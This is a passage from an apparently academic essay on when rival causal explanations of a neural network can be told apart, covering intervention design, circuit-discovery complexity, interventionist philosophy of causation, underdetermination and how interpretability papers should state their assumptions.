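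The criterion shows why four experiments are enough. The eight variables can be numbered from 0 to 7 in binary, so that each has a three-digit label such as 011. The first experiment sets every variable whose first digit is 1, and the next two do the same for the second and third digits. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so at least one of these experiments sets one of them and leaves the other free. An arrow between them disappears if it points to the variable that was set and remains if it points the other way. The fourth experiment is plain observation, used to find which pairs are connected.

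Fewer experiments are enough when observation has already fixed the direction of some arrows, because only variables joined by an arrow of unknown direction need different labels. In the three-variable example, X and Z can share the label 0 while Y gets 1, so one experiment on Y is enough. Hauser and Bühlmann (2013), in *Two Optimal Strategies for Active Learning of Causal Models From Interventional Data*, prove Eberhardt's conjecture that the number of experiments needed is log₂(k), rounded up, where k is the size of the largest group of variables in which arrows of unknown direction join every pair. Their algorithm finds a smallest set of experiments in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of variables.

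### Ties that break when the same case runs twice

Some different causal models predict the same frequencies under every intervention. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016) give an example in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* with two hidden coins, each worth −1 or 1 with equal probability. In both models, X is the value of the first coin. Y is X times the second coin in one model and the second coin alone in the other. Whether someone sets X to −1 or 1, Y is −1 half the time and 1 half the time in both models, so no experiment that records only these frequencies can distinguish them.

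Suppose someone sets X to −1 and Y turns out to be 1. The models differ on what Y would have been if X had been 1 and the coins had landed the same way. In the first model, the second coin must have been −1, so Y would have been −1. In the second model, Y would still have been 1. So the models are not counterfactually equivalent, although they are interventionally equivalent. Bongers and colleagues show that counterfactual equivalence implies interventional equivalence, which implies observational equivalence, and that neither implication holds in reverse.

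A doctor can't give the same patient both treatments under identical circumstances, so a tie of this kind may be permanent in medicine. In a neural network, the coins would be part of the input, so a researcher can break the tie by running the same input twice with different values of X. Researchers do this with interchange interventions when they compare outputs separately for each base input. If they instead pool the outputs and report only how often each occurs, the tie remains.

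### Why the graph criterion does not settle ties in networks

The three graphs share the variables X, Y and Z, so "set Y" is the same experiment for each. But explanations of a network have no variables in common until researchers fix the alignment maps. The p-explanation and the q-explanation of the XOR network use the same algorithm and therefore the same causal graph, so they would be equivalent under the criterion. Yet making BOTH false is a different experiment for each, because it means setting p under the first explanation and q under the second.

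Once the maps are fixed, we can translate both explanations into predictions about the same units and compare the predictions. The direction of the arrows between units is then rarely in doubt, because researchers can read it from the network's wiring. They disagree about which units matter and what the units' values stand for, and a causal graph doesn't specify what a value stands for.

The theorem also assumes that every combination of values has some chance of occurring. Networks violate this assumption because their units are exact functions of the input. In the two-copy network, for example, A always equals B unless someone intervenes. One graph might have an arrow to the output from A only, and another from B only. According to the criterion, observation can separate these graphs, which is true for most systems but not when A and B are exact copies.

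### Checking every case

In a small network with discrete values, a researcher can prove a tie by running every test in the reference family. Each copy in the two-copy network can be left alone, set to 0 or set to 1, which gives nine settings and, with two inputs, 18 tests. The circuit {A, B} passes all of them. If we allow soft interventions on N, the number of copies that are 1, the N-explanation also passes them all. Their tie is therefore degeneracy relative to this family, though a mild case, since N only summarises A and B.

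The number of tests grows quickly with the number of units. Twenty such units have 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible settings for each input, and units with continuous values have infinitely many. Méloux and colleagues could enumerate explanations of their logic-gate networks only because the networks were tiny.

A constraint solver can sometimes cover all the cases without listing them. The researcher writes the network and the explanation as equations and has the solver search for a case in which the two disagree. Any case it finds is a counterexample. If it proves that no such case exists, the network and the explanation agree throughout the stated domain. The solver may also fail to do either.

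In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) obtained all three kinds of answer. The first experiments used a language model with about 8,000 parameters that picks the closing quotation mark or bracket to match an opening one. Each task had only 128 inputs, so the circuits' answers could be checked by running them all. The solver was useful for covering infinitely many interventions. It proved that both circuits' decisions stay the same when every number in the final hidden state changes by up to 0.01. For a retrained version of the model, it found no violations but could not settle the claim for 64 of the 128 inputs in each task. Retraining without a normalisation step, which rescales the hidden state, removed this difficulty.

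A single inequality can cover all these changes because the last step of the model without normalisation is linear. Suppose the right answer leads the wrong one by 0.6, and the absolute differences between the two answers' weights sum to 40. Changing each input to that step by at most 0.01 can reduce the lead by at most 0.01 × 40 = 0.4, so it can't reverse the decision. The same holds for any limit below 0.6 / 40 = 0.015.

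To make a model the size of GPT-2 manageable for the solver, Somani removed the normalisation and replaced attention heads with short programs. The solver then verified a three-connection circuit on 1,280 prompts in about 67 seconds. This proof applies only to the rebuilt model, and Somani does not claim that the model lacks redundant mechanisms. Proving that one circuit gives the right answers doesn't show whether a rival does too. In the small model, for example, after Somani replaced an attention head with a program, ordinary retraining restored the correct answers through a route that bypassed the program.

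To prove a tie, a researcher has to verify both rivals. Hadad and colleagues join a network to a copy of the circuit so that both receive the same input, then use a verifier to check whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than a tolerance δ. If two circuits both pass this test on the same region of inputs, their outputs differ by at most 2δ everywhere in the region, so two verifications prove an approximate tie over infinitely many inputs. On small regions around images, between 9.5% and 46.5% of circuits chosen by sampling passed, depending on the dataset, whereas all the circuits found with the verifier did. Even for these small image classifiers, finding a circuit took between 3 and 50 minutes on average with the verifier, compared with less than a second by sampling.

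### A proof from symmetry

If a network has two interchangeable parts, one proof can cover every test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives such a proof for the output query on the two-copy network, and the argument extends to any family of queries that treats the two copies alike. Let σ exchange the names A and B everywhere.

1. The network's equations are A = X, B = X and Y = A OR B. After the exchange they are B = X, A = X and Y = B OR A, which is the same network.
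2. The exchange turns each query q into a query σ(q). For example, "set A to 1" becomes "set B to 1". By step 1, the network gives the same answer to both.
3. The exchange turns the circuit {A} into {B}, so {A} answers q exactly as {B} answers σ(q). The error of {A} on q therefore equals the error of {B} on σ(q).
4. Suppose the family contains σ(q) whenever it contains q, and gives both the same weight. The loss of {A} and the loss of {B} are then sums of the same terms in a different order, so they are equal.

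A preference for small or simple circuits cannot break the tie if it gives a circuit the same score before and after the exchange, because {A} and {B} then receive the same bonus or penalty. Symmetric tests cannot rank one circuit above the other either.

The proof holds even if both circuits are wrong. {A} and {B} each fail some single-unit interventions, with equal losses, while {A, B} passes. Equal rank is therefore a weaker result than degeneracy. Some interventions separate {A} from {B}, but each one that favours {A} has a mirror image that favours {B}. To prove degeneracy, the researcher also has to show that one of the two circuits has zero error throughout a symmetric family, which implies that the other does too. For example, {A} makes no errors in the family that always gives both copies the same value, so {B} makes none either.

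A Boolean network from Hadad and colleagues shows which ties symmetry covers. It has inputs x and y and six components: v₁ equals y, v₂ and v₃ both equal x, v₄ and v₅ both equal x XOR y, and v₆ equals 0. The output is 1 when an odd number of components are 1. v₂ and v₃ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, so the output always equals y. If we count missing components as 0, a direct count shows that 16 of the 64 possible circuits give the right output on all four inputs. Five of the 16 contain no smaller circuit that also works: {v₁}, {v₂, v₄}, {v₂, v₅}, {v₃, v₄} and {v₃, v₅}.

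Exchanging v₂ with v₃, or v₄ with v₅, leaves the network unchanged. These exchanges can turn any of the four pairs into any other, so no symmetric preference can choose among the pairs. They never turn a pair into {v₁}, so a symmetric preference can choose {v₁} over the pairs, as a preference for the smallest circuit does. But {v₁} is wrong about the intact network when both inputs are 0 and v₂ is set to 1, because it predicts an output of 0 and the actual output is 1.

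Exact symmetry requires two units with the same incoming and outgoing weights, which is unlikely in a trained network. If two units are nearly identical, the result holds approximately. Suppose the network's answers to q and σ(q) always differ by at most ε, and so do {A}'s answer to q and {B}'s answer to σ(q). If the error is the absolute difference between two outputs, the losses of {A} and {B} differ by at most 2ε.

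### The cost of the search

Without a symmetry or a small list of cases, someone has to look for a separating intervention. Checking a proposed one takes only one run of the network and a comparison with the two explanations' predictions, but finding one can be extremely hard. A standard construction from complexity theory turns any logical formula into a network that outputs 1 exactly when its inputs make the formula true. Suppose one explanation of this network is the formula itself, and its rival is that the output is always 0. The inputs that separate them are exactly those that make the formula true, so a general method for finding separating inputs would solve the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. No known method solves that problem quickly in every case, and none exists unless P = NP. If only one of the 2³⁰ possible settings of 30 inputs makes the formula true, a million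 random tests have about a 0.1% chance of including it.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove similar results for the search for circuits. One problem they study is to find a circuit of at most u neurons that produces a given network's output on a single given input. This is NP-hard, and it remains intractable when restricted to shallow networks. Many of the problems they study are also hard to approximate, even with methods that are allowed to err in a small share of cases. They find that problems about all possible inputs differ in difficulty from problems about known inputs, and connect this to circuits that look faithful in tests but are not faithful in general.

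These worst-case results show that there are networks on which every fast method will fail, but not that the networks researchers care about are among them.

Adolfi and colleagues also identify easier questions, such as how to find a quasi-minimal circuit. This is a circuit that works and has at least one known breaking point, a component whose removal makes it fail. A binary search can find such a circuit by listing the components in any order and testing the circuit made of the first half. If that circuit works, the search tries a shorter initial part of the list, and if it fails, a longer one. The search ends with a working circuit that fails when its last component is removed. For 1,000 components this takes about ten tests. The rest of the circuit may contain any number of useless components.

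A more thorough search removes components one at a time until removing any one more would make the circuit fail. The number of tests can grow with the square of the number of components. The resulting circuit can still contain unnecessary components. In the Boolean network, the circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} fails if any one component is missing, so all three seem essential, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves {v₁}, which works.

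Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets to find out whether a smaller circuit exists. Every working circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set. If there are three blocking sets, no two of which share a component, every working circuit has at least three components. In general, the best lower bound is the size of the smallest collection of components that includes one from every blocking set. Computing this bound is another NP-complete problem, but modern solvers can often do it. In some runs the bound equalled the size of the circuit already found, which proved that no smaller circuit works, though another of the same size still might. The method requires a test that a working circuit always still passes when components are added. The output test on the Boolean network does not meet this requirement, because {v₁} works and {v₁, v₂} does not.

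### Choosing the next intervention

A researcher can run only some of the possible interventions, so it makes sense to choose those that will rule out the most rival explanations. For causal graphs, Hauser and Bühlmann choose the single variable that, when set, leaves the fewest arrows of unknown direction in the worst case. In the three graphs, setting Y always reveals the direction of both arrows, but setting X may leave the direction of the arrow between Y and Z unknown, so their rule selects Y.

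*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests assigning each explanation a probability and choosing the query expected to reduce uncertainty most. Suppose the five smallest circuits of the Boolean network are equally probable and both inputs are 0. If the researcher sets v₁ to 1, only {v₁} predicts an output of 1, so the candidates split one against four. Setting v₂ to 1 splits them two against three. The researcher should set v₂, because the expected information is 0.97 bits, compared with 0.72 bits for setting v₁.

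The network then outputs 1, which leaves {v₂, v₄} and {v₂, v₅}. Setting v₄ alone to 1 also gives an output of 1, so only {v₂, v₄} remains. Two well-chosen tests have reduced five candidates to one, but the remaining circuit is wrong because it predicts 0 when v₃ is set to 1, while the network's output changes to 1. The list of candidates did not include the full circuit, the only one that matches the network under all single-component interventions. Khanzadeh and colleagues' procedure has the same weakness, so it is worth reserving some tests for random interventions or for ones on which the candidates agree.

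In a large network, nobody can list every intervention and compare how each one separates the candidate explanations. One can instead start from an internal state and adjust it step by step to widen the gap between two explanations' predictions, much as Ladner and Althoff searched for inputs that made a replacement's error large. The search has to stay within the reference family, or it may end in a state too far from normal operation to be informative.

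The two-copy network was easy because we knew in advance which units to set. When a backup pathway operates only in certain contexts, a researcher has to find both the right units and the right inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls it an open problem to find a family of interventions that separates such pathways.

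## Whether the line between degeneracy and weak testing is principled

Even a complete proof that two explanations tie covers only one reference family of interventions. Someone who prefers another family can accept the proof and still call the tests weak. If there is no reason to prefer one family over another, "degeneracy" and "weak testing" may be two names for the same tie, and researchers could use whichever term suits them. The interventionist theory of causation might give a reason to prefer some families, because it defines what an intervention is and explains the meaning of causal claims in terms of interventions.

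### Woodward's conditions on an intervention

James Woodward set out the standard version of the theory in the book *Making Things Happen* (2003) and restates it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. To show whether X causes Y, an intervention on X must meet four conditions:

- It alone determines the value of X.
- It does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
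- It does not itself result from something that affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- It leaves all other causes of Y as they were, apart from those that lie between X and Y.

A drug trial fails the second condition if patients recover because taking a pill gives them hope. An experiment on whether barometer readings cause storms fails the third if the experimenter sets the dial according to the air pressure, which also affects the weather.

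A program that overwrites one activation and lets the rest of the network run normally meets all four conditions. An intervention that goes through an alignment map may not. In Sutter and colleagues' experiment on gender and verbs, the exchange was supposed to change the subject's gender, but it also moved the hidden state along a separate direction that controls the verb. It therefore fails the second condition as an intervention on gender, though it passes as an intervention on the map's own coordinate, which mixes the two directions. Whether the exchange was a proper intervention depends on which variable it was meant to change.

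Causal claims depend on the choice of variables in another way too. Baumgartner's *The Logical Form of Interventionism* examines the 2003 definition, by which X is a direct cause of Y relative to a set of variables if some possible intervention on X changes Y while we hold all the other variables in the set fixed. In the two-copy network, A and B copy the input X, and the output Y is 1 if either copy is. If the set contains only X, A and Y, then X is a direct cause of Y, because with A held at 0, changing X changes B and therefore Y. If the set also contains B, X is no longer a direct cause, because holding both copies fixed also fixes Y. Both statements are true regardless of anyone's opinion.

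Woodward does not require that anyone be able to carry out the intervention. The moon's gravity causes the tides, yet any physical process that moved the moon, such as the approach of another massive body, might also disturb the tides directly. We can still use Newton's theory to work out what would happen if only the moon's pull changed, and for Woodward that is enough to count the moon's gravity as a cause. But the intervention has to make sense. We have no idea what it would be to change a raven into a lizard, so on the stricter of the two versions Woodward discusses, being a raven is not a cause of an animal's colour.

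Physical obstacles to intervention rarely arise in a neural network, but some interventions still make no sense. Suppose a set of variables contains A, B and N, where N is how many of the copies A and B are 1. No intervention can change N while holding A and B fixed. According to Baumgartner, the 2003 definition then implies that N is not a direct cause of the output relative to this set, while Woodward, in a 2008 paper, treats such a claim as ill-defined. Neither view rules out the N-explanation, because N is a direct cause relative to the set containing only X, N and Y.

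### Whether explanations that never disagree differ in content

Woodward's encyclopedia entry gives two sets of equations that fit the same observations. With numbers filled in, the first is

Y = 2X + U,  Z = X + 3Y + V

and the second is

Y = 2X + U,  Z = 7X + W, where W = 3U + V

The two sets have the same solutions. But if someone raises Y by 1 and leaves X, U and V alone, Z rises by 3 under the first set and stays the same under the second. On the interventionist view, this difference makes them different causal claims. Baumgartner quotes Woodward's slogan, "No causal difference without a difference in manipulability relations". In the 2008 paper, Woodward adds that rival causal claims must predict different results under some well-defined intervention, and that otherwise one or both lack a clear sense.

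For interventionists, two explanations of a network make the same causal claim if they agree under every possible intervention, including the many that are not permitted. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has accused interventionists of confusing a causal claim with one way of testing it. Woodward replies that a claim's truth depends on what would happen under an intervention, whether or not anyone can perform it. The circuits {A} and {B} therefore make different causal claims even for a researcher who can only replace whole layers, because it is clear what setting B alone would mean.

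Philosophers of science have studied the same question for theories that agree on all observations. Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010), in *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*, discuss the proposal that such theories are one theory in two formulations. This is obviously right for a theory written in French and its German translation. It also seems right for an example of Einstein's. When a magnet and a wire move relative to each other, the older physics explained the resulting current one way if the magnet was moving and another way if the wire was, although the current was the same. Einstein treated the two explanations as descriptions of one situation, but had to give up the idea that one of the objects was really at rest. Frost-Arnold and Magnus argue that, outside trivial cases, treating two theories as one always requires us to stop believing in something that at least one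 of them seemed to describe.

Some ties in networks are as trivial as the translation. In an XOR network from an appendix to Méloux and colleagues' paper, some mappings used the same units and only swapped the labels "true" and "false". The tie between the circuit {A, B} and the N-explanation is less trivial. With soft interventions, the two predict the same output in every test, but only {A, B} specifies which copy is 1 when just one of them is. We would have to treat that detail as unimportant to call them the same explanation, even though a researcher who reads the units directly can see that it is real.

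Méloux and colleagues compare their results to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which they say posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. For a weight on a spring, the Lagrangian method starts from the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, written in terms of position and velocity. The Hamiltonian method starts from the sum of the two energies, written in terms of position and momentum. Both give the equation mass × acceleration = −stiffness × displacement. In ordinary cases a standard procedure converts either formulation into the other, which is a good reason to call them one theory. Some philosophers of physics disagree because the mathematical structures differ.

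The comparison with the two formulations of mechanics suits the relabelled mappings, but not mappings that place "at least one" at different units, because those predict different outputs when someone interchanges two variables at once. No experiment separates the two formulations, so their coexistence is no reason to accept a tie between mappings that predict different results for an intervention nobody has run.

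### Doing without the line

One response is to give up the distinction and speak only of equivalence relative to chosen tests and maps. The philosopher Magnus defines underdetermination in a similar way, relative to a set of rival theories, a standard of responsible choice, and circumstances in which that standard does not allow a choice. Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability has no true concept labels to recover, so researchers should ask what they can learn about a model through the interactions available to them. The two-copy network seems to support this response, since the same tie counts as weak testing under one reference family and as degeneracy under another, although the network has not changed.

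This seems to leave no room for ordinary criticism. In the XOR network, deleting q and checking the output was a bad test of whether p carries BOTH. But if we can say only that the test was weak relative to some other family of interventions, the researcher can answer that the other family is of no interest.

A relativist can reply that the standard for a test comes from the explanations being tested. The p-explanation and the q-explanation predict different results when p changes while q is still running. The test left out this intervention, so it was too weak for the claims it was meant to support. More generally, a reference family should include every intervention for which the tied explanations predict different results. A researcher can shrink this family only by claiming less, for example by stating that the p-explanation applies only when q is absent. This reply works, but it concedes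 that there is a line between degeneracy and weak testing, because the content of the claims determines which tests are too weak.

### Taking the largest family as the standard

Neural networks also differ from what most sciences study because, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, researchers can access the whole system and intervene on it in any way they like. They could therefore adopt the family of interventions that contains every setting of every activation on every input. No better instrument could enlarge this family, so any tie that remains after all these interventions is final. Strong abstraction applies a version of this idea by including every intervention that has a counterpart under the alignment map.

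Which family of interventions is largest depends on what counts as a variable. To compute s = ReLU(x + y), a chip has to add the two inputs in some order. Suppose one person says that it starts with x and another says that it starts with y. Their accounts agree for every setting of every unit. But if someone could reset the running total to 0 after the first number is added, then on the input (1, 0), s would be 0 if x went in first and 1 if y did. Most researchers would say that this difference concerns the chip and not the network. That is a sensible reason to stop at the activations, since the same network can run on different chips. But it rests on a decision about what we are trying to explain, which we can't settle by comparing the sizes of the families.

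The largest family also gives weight to states that the network never reaches by itself. In the three-unit network, h₂ = 1 is such a state, and the result there counts against the explanation that places the signal at h₃ alone. A defender of the largest family can rightly reply that an explanation meant only for normal operation should say so, and that the result at h₂ = 1 then does not refute it. But the largest family is then the standard only for explanations without stated limits.

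A large family of interventions also does not restrict the alignment maps. Every algorithm for the task still passes if the maps can be any invertible function, even though Sutter and colleagues' theorem allows every interchange intervention.

### Letting the purpose choose the family

If the size of the family can't settle what we are trying to explain, perhaps the researcher's purpose can, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues. In its view, a network has no single correct explanation, because people want explanations for different purposes. But once a researcher has fixed the queries, the admissible explanations and the measure of error, the best explanation is a matter of fact about the network and the task. Someone who plans to steer the three-unit network has reason to choose a different family from someone who wants to know how its signal normally travels, and either can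 still be wrong about the result.

However, purposes are often too vague to determine the family of permitted interventions. Two teams may both want to understand how a language model adds. If one tests whether a circuit gives the right sums and the other swaps the carry between sums, they may disagree about whether the same tie between explanations reflects degeneracy or weak testing. An engineer who wants an explanation that will hold on prompts nobody has thought of yet has a clear purpose but can't list the inputs it requires.

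The best reply is that a purpose can rule out some families without picking exactly one. The engineer's purpose rules out a test on a single template, even if it leaves open which prompts to add. If several families suit the purpose equally well but give different verdicts, the researcher should report each verdict.

Stating the purpose does not settle every dispute. Makelov and colleagues disagreed with Wu and colleagues partly about whether the effect in GPT-2 was large enough to matter and whether the model's units are the proper coordinates, and people with the same goal could disagree about both. Méloux and colleagues are therefore too optimistic in suggesting that the disagreement goes away once each side states its goals, on the grounds that the disputed explanation still allows prediction and control.

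### One network, one algorithm

Realists about mechanisms would reject this dependence on purposes. A trained network has one set of weights and carries out one sequence of operations on each input, so there should be one true account of how it works, and a tie means only that we have not found it. Some of the earlier examples support this view. The joint explanation replaced the p-explanation and the q-explanation, and a similar combination replaced two rival mappings in a simple network built to behave like one of Méloux and colleagues' XOR networks. In both cases, each rival had described part of one structure.

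But not every tie is due to ignorance. Makelov and colleagues and Wu and colleagues knew every equation of the three-unit network, and they still disagreed about whether the diagonal of h₁ and h₂ carries the input. No further fact about the network would have settled this, because they needed a standard for which coordinates count. The full set of equations is one true account, but interpretability researchers are trying to simplify it, and there may be several correct ways to do so.

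A realist can answer that correct summaries at different levels of detail do not compete, and that the way the network is built makes some coordinates better than others. Makelov and colleagues gave a reason of this kind when they objected to mixing activations from different components. This answer is reasonable, but it requires the realist to defend a restriction on maps, as everyone else must. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a realist who wants to recover the true algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out. Realism may therefore affect how a researcher describes a tie, but it does not reduce the number of tests needed to break it.

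### From "relative" to "arbitrary"

Whether two explanations tie depends on the network, the family of interventions and the map class, but once we specify these, the answer is a mathematical fact. The two verdicts on whether the circuits {A} and {B} tie don't contradict each other, because they concern different families of interventions. Anyone can check both verdicts using the network's equations.

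For most claims, the choice of family is not arbitrary: some choices are better than others. A family that leaves out the interventions on which the tied explanations disagree is too small to tell them apart, whatever the researcher prefers. Enlarging a family also never removes an intervention that separates the explanations, so a finding of weak tests does not depend on exactly where the reference family ends.

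The line between degeneracy and weak testing is vague in places, though most cases are not close to it. Suppose two explanations are both meant to describe only normal operation, and they differ about a hidden state that no input produces but that is close to states that some inputs do produce. Researchers can reasonably disagree on whether that state counts as normal. If it does, the tie between the explanations is due to weak tests, and if it doesn't, the tie is degeneracy. Nothing in the network settles which description is correct.

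Map classes are harder to defend this way. Checking the explanation's own predictions does not rule out the lookup map for the XOR network, and researchers have not agreed on how much of the computation a map may do.

### Lessons from the debate on underdetermination

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes transient underdetermination, where the evidence we have is not enough to choose between theories, from permanent underdetermination, where no possible evidence would be enough. Weak testing corresponds to the first and degeneracy to the second, if we treat the reference family as all possible evidence.

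Some philosophers have argued that every scientific theory has rivals with exactly the same observable consequences. Laudan and Leplin (1991), in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination*, reject this. Their argument has three premises:

- What scientists can observe changes as they develop new instruments and methods.
- A theory predicts observations only together with auxiliary assumptions, for example about how the instruments work.
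- Scientists revise those assumptions and add new ones.

Two theories can be judged equivalent only relative to the current state of science, because later work may distinguish them.

The first premise fits neural networks only in part. Researchers can already set any activation, so no future instrument will add to what is possible in principle, but in practice their interventions have changed from ablating single units to exchanging rotated directions and cutting individual connections. The other two premises fit very well. An alignment map is an auxiliary assumption, since the claim that a network computes BOTH yields no prediction about any unit until a map assigns BOTH a location, and researchers keep revising which maps they allow. These revisions can create equivalences as well as remove them. When Sutter and colleagues replaced rotations with flexible maps, a clear difference between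 two algorithms disappeared. Laudan and Leplin's argument implies that an equivalence is not guaranteed to last, but for networks the same is true of a difference if the class of allowed maps changes.

Critics of Laudan and Leplin reply that a theory may always have some equivalent rival, even if it is not always the same one. In 1996, André Kukla gave a method for constructing such rivals to any theory. One rival is that the theory is false but its observable consequences are true. Another is that the world follows the theory only when someone is observing. Kyle Stanford objects that these rivals, like Descartes' evil demon, cast equal doubt on every belief and so raise no special problem for science.

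Kukla's second rival is less of a threat to explanations of networks, because a network's equations are available and contain no term for whether the network is being observed. But a milder version is a serious possibility. A network may follow an explanation on all the inputs that researchers have tested and depart from it on others, as the networks trained on coloured digits did. Researchers can confirm or refute this hypothesis by testing more inputs.

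Sutter and colleagues' theorem is closer to what Kukla wanted, because its proof constructs specific rivals rather than just raising a general doubt, so Stanford's objection doesn't apply to it. Critics have to explain instead what is wrong with the maps. They can do this for the lookup map, but they don't yet have a general rule.

Laudan and Leplin also argue that two theories with the same observable consequences can differ in how well the evidence supports them, for example because only one follows from a more general theory that has succeeded elsewhere. The same reasoning may apply to circuits. If two circuits in a language model do equally well under the permitted interventions, but only one uses a mechanism that researchers have confirmed in several other models, that is some evidence for it. The evidence is indirect, since networks can learn the same task in different ways, but it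 does not require an intervention that separates the two circuits.

### What a published claim should state

If a tie depends on the family and the map class, a claim that leaves these out is incomplete. A reader needs to know at least which interventions the researcher performed, which maps were admissible, which inputs the claim covers and what else it assumes. For the XOR network, a complete claim might read as follows:

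- **Interventions:** giving s, or p and q together, the values they take on another input.
- **Maps:** each variable of the algorithm corresponds to a group of whole units.
- **Inputs:** all four.
- **Result:** the joint explanation predicts every output correctly, while the p-explanation and the q-explanation, tested by exchanging p alone or q alone, do not.
- **Not covered:** values that no input produces.

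Joshi and colleagues use the example of a model that refuses harmful requests to show how leaving out a claim's limits can mislead. If changing certain activations makes the model refuse more often, the researcher can conclude that this intervention affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the activations are the refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new ways of getting round the model's safeguards.

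In *Position*, Lin and Liu (May 2026) checked whether interpretability papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. For experiments that copy activations between runs, these include the assumptions that the circuit contains every relevant pathway and that the copying does not activate a dormant one. They chose ten papers on circuit discovery, activation patching, causal abstraction, probing and sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations down into more readable features. One person coded all ten papers.

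| Question about the paper | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it discuss its assumptions in a section of their own? | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Does it include a test that could refute the causal claim? | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Does it use a score, such as IIA, in place of stated assumptions? | 5 | 3 | 2 |

In the first row, "partly" means that the paper discusses some assumptions elsewhere. Both papers that clearly separate scores from assumptions are critiques of existing methods, and one is the conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper.

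Two people then coded 30 papers. They found no section on assumptions in any of them, and 19 or 26 of the papers, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements, used a score in place of assumptions. This larger audit is much weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the coders saw only the title, abstract, venue, year and type of method, and couldn't tell from an abstract whether the main text had a section on assumptions. Lin and Liu still treat the zero out of 30 as their most robust finding. The coders also agreed poorly on how fully papers disclosed their assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The audit of ten papers is more informative because the coder searched the main texts, but Lin and Liu selected those papers deliberately and say the results don't show how common the problem is.

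Lin and Liu's proposal does not depend on the exact numbers. They want papers to state in the abstract whether a claim is causal and what strategy supports it. Papers would also list their assumptions in a numbered section, test each one or say what result would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. Economists have long followed a similar convention, which made clear what they disagreed about but did not end their disputes about causes. Lin and Liu acknowledge the risk that such sections will become boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers check whether the listed assumptions are substantive.

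A more serious objection is that authors can disclose everything and still choose a family that suits them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that its framework does not prevent this. In the two-copy network, a researcher who admits only {A} and the empty circuit as candidates will find {A} to be the unique best explanation of the output. Adding only the query "set B to 0" gives the same result, even when {B} and {A, B} are also candidates. A report of either result would be accurate but misleading.

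Disclosure makes this kind of choice easier to catch. A reader who sees that the only added query was "set B to 0" can ask about "set A to 0", and can run it if the network is public. For a company's unreleased model, the reader may have to rely on the authors. Choosing the family of interventions before seeing any results would help in both cases, and other sciences use preregistration for this. Preregistration would not stop a researcher who knows in advance which family is favourable, so it also makes sense to let someone who supports a rival explanation choose some of the interventions.
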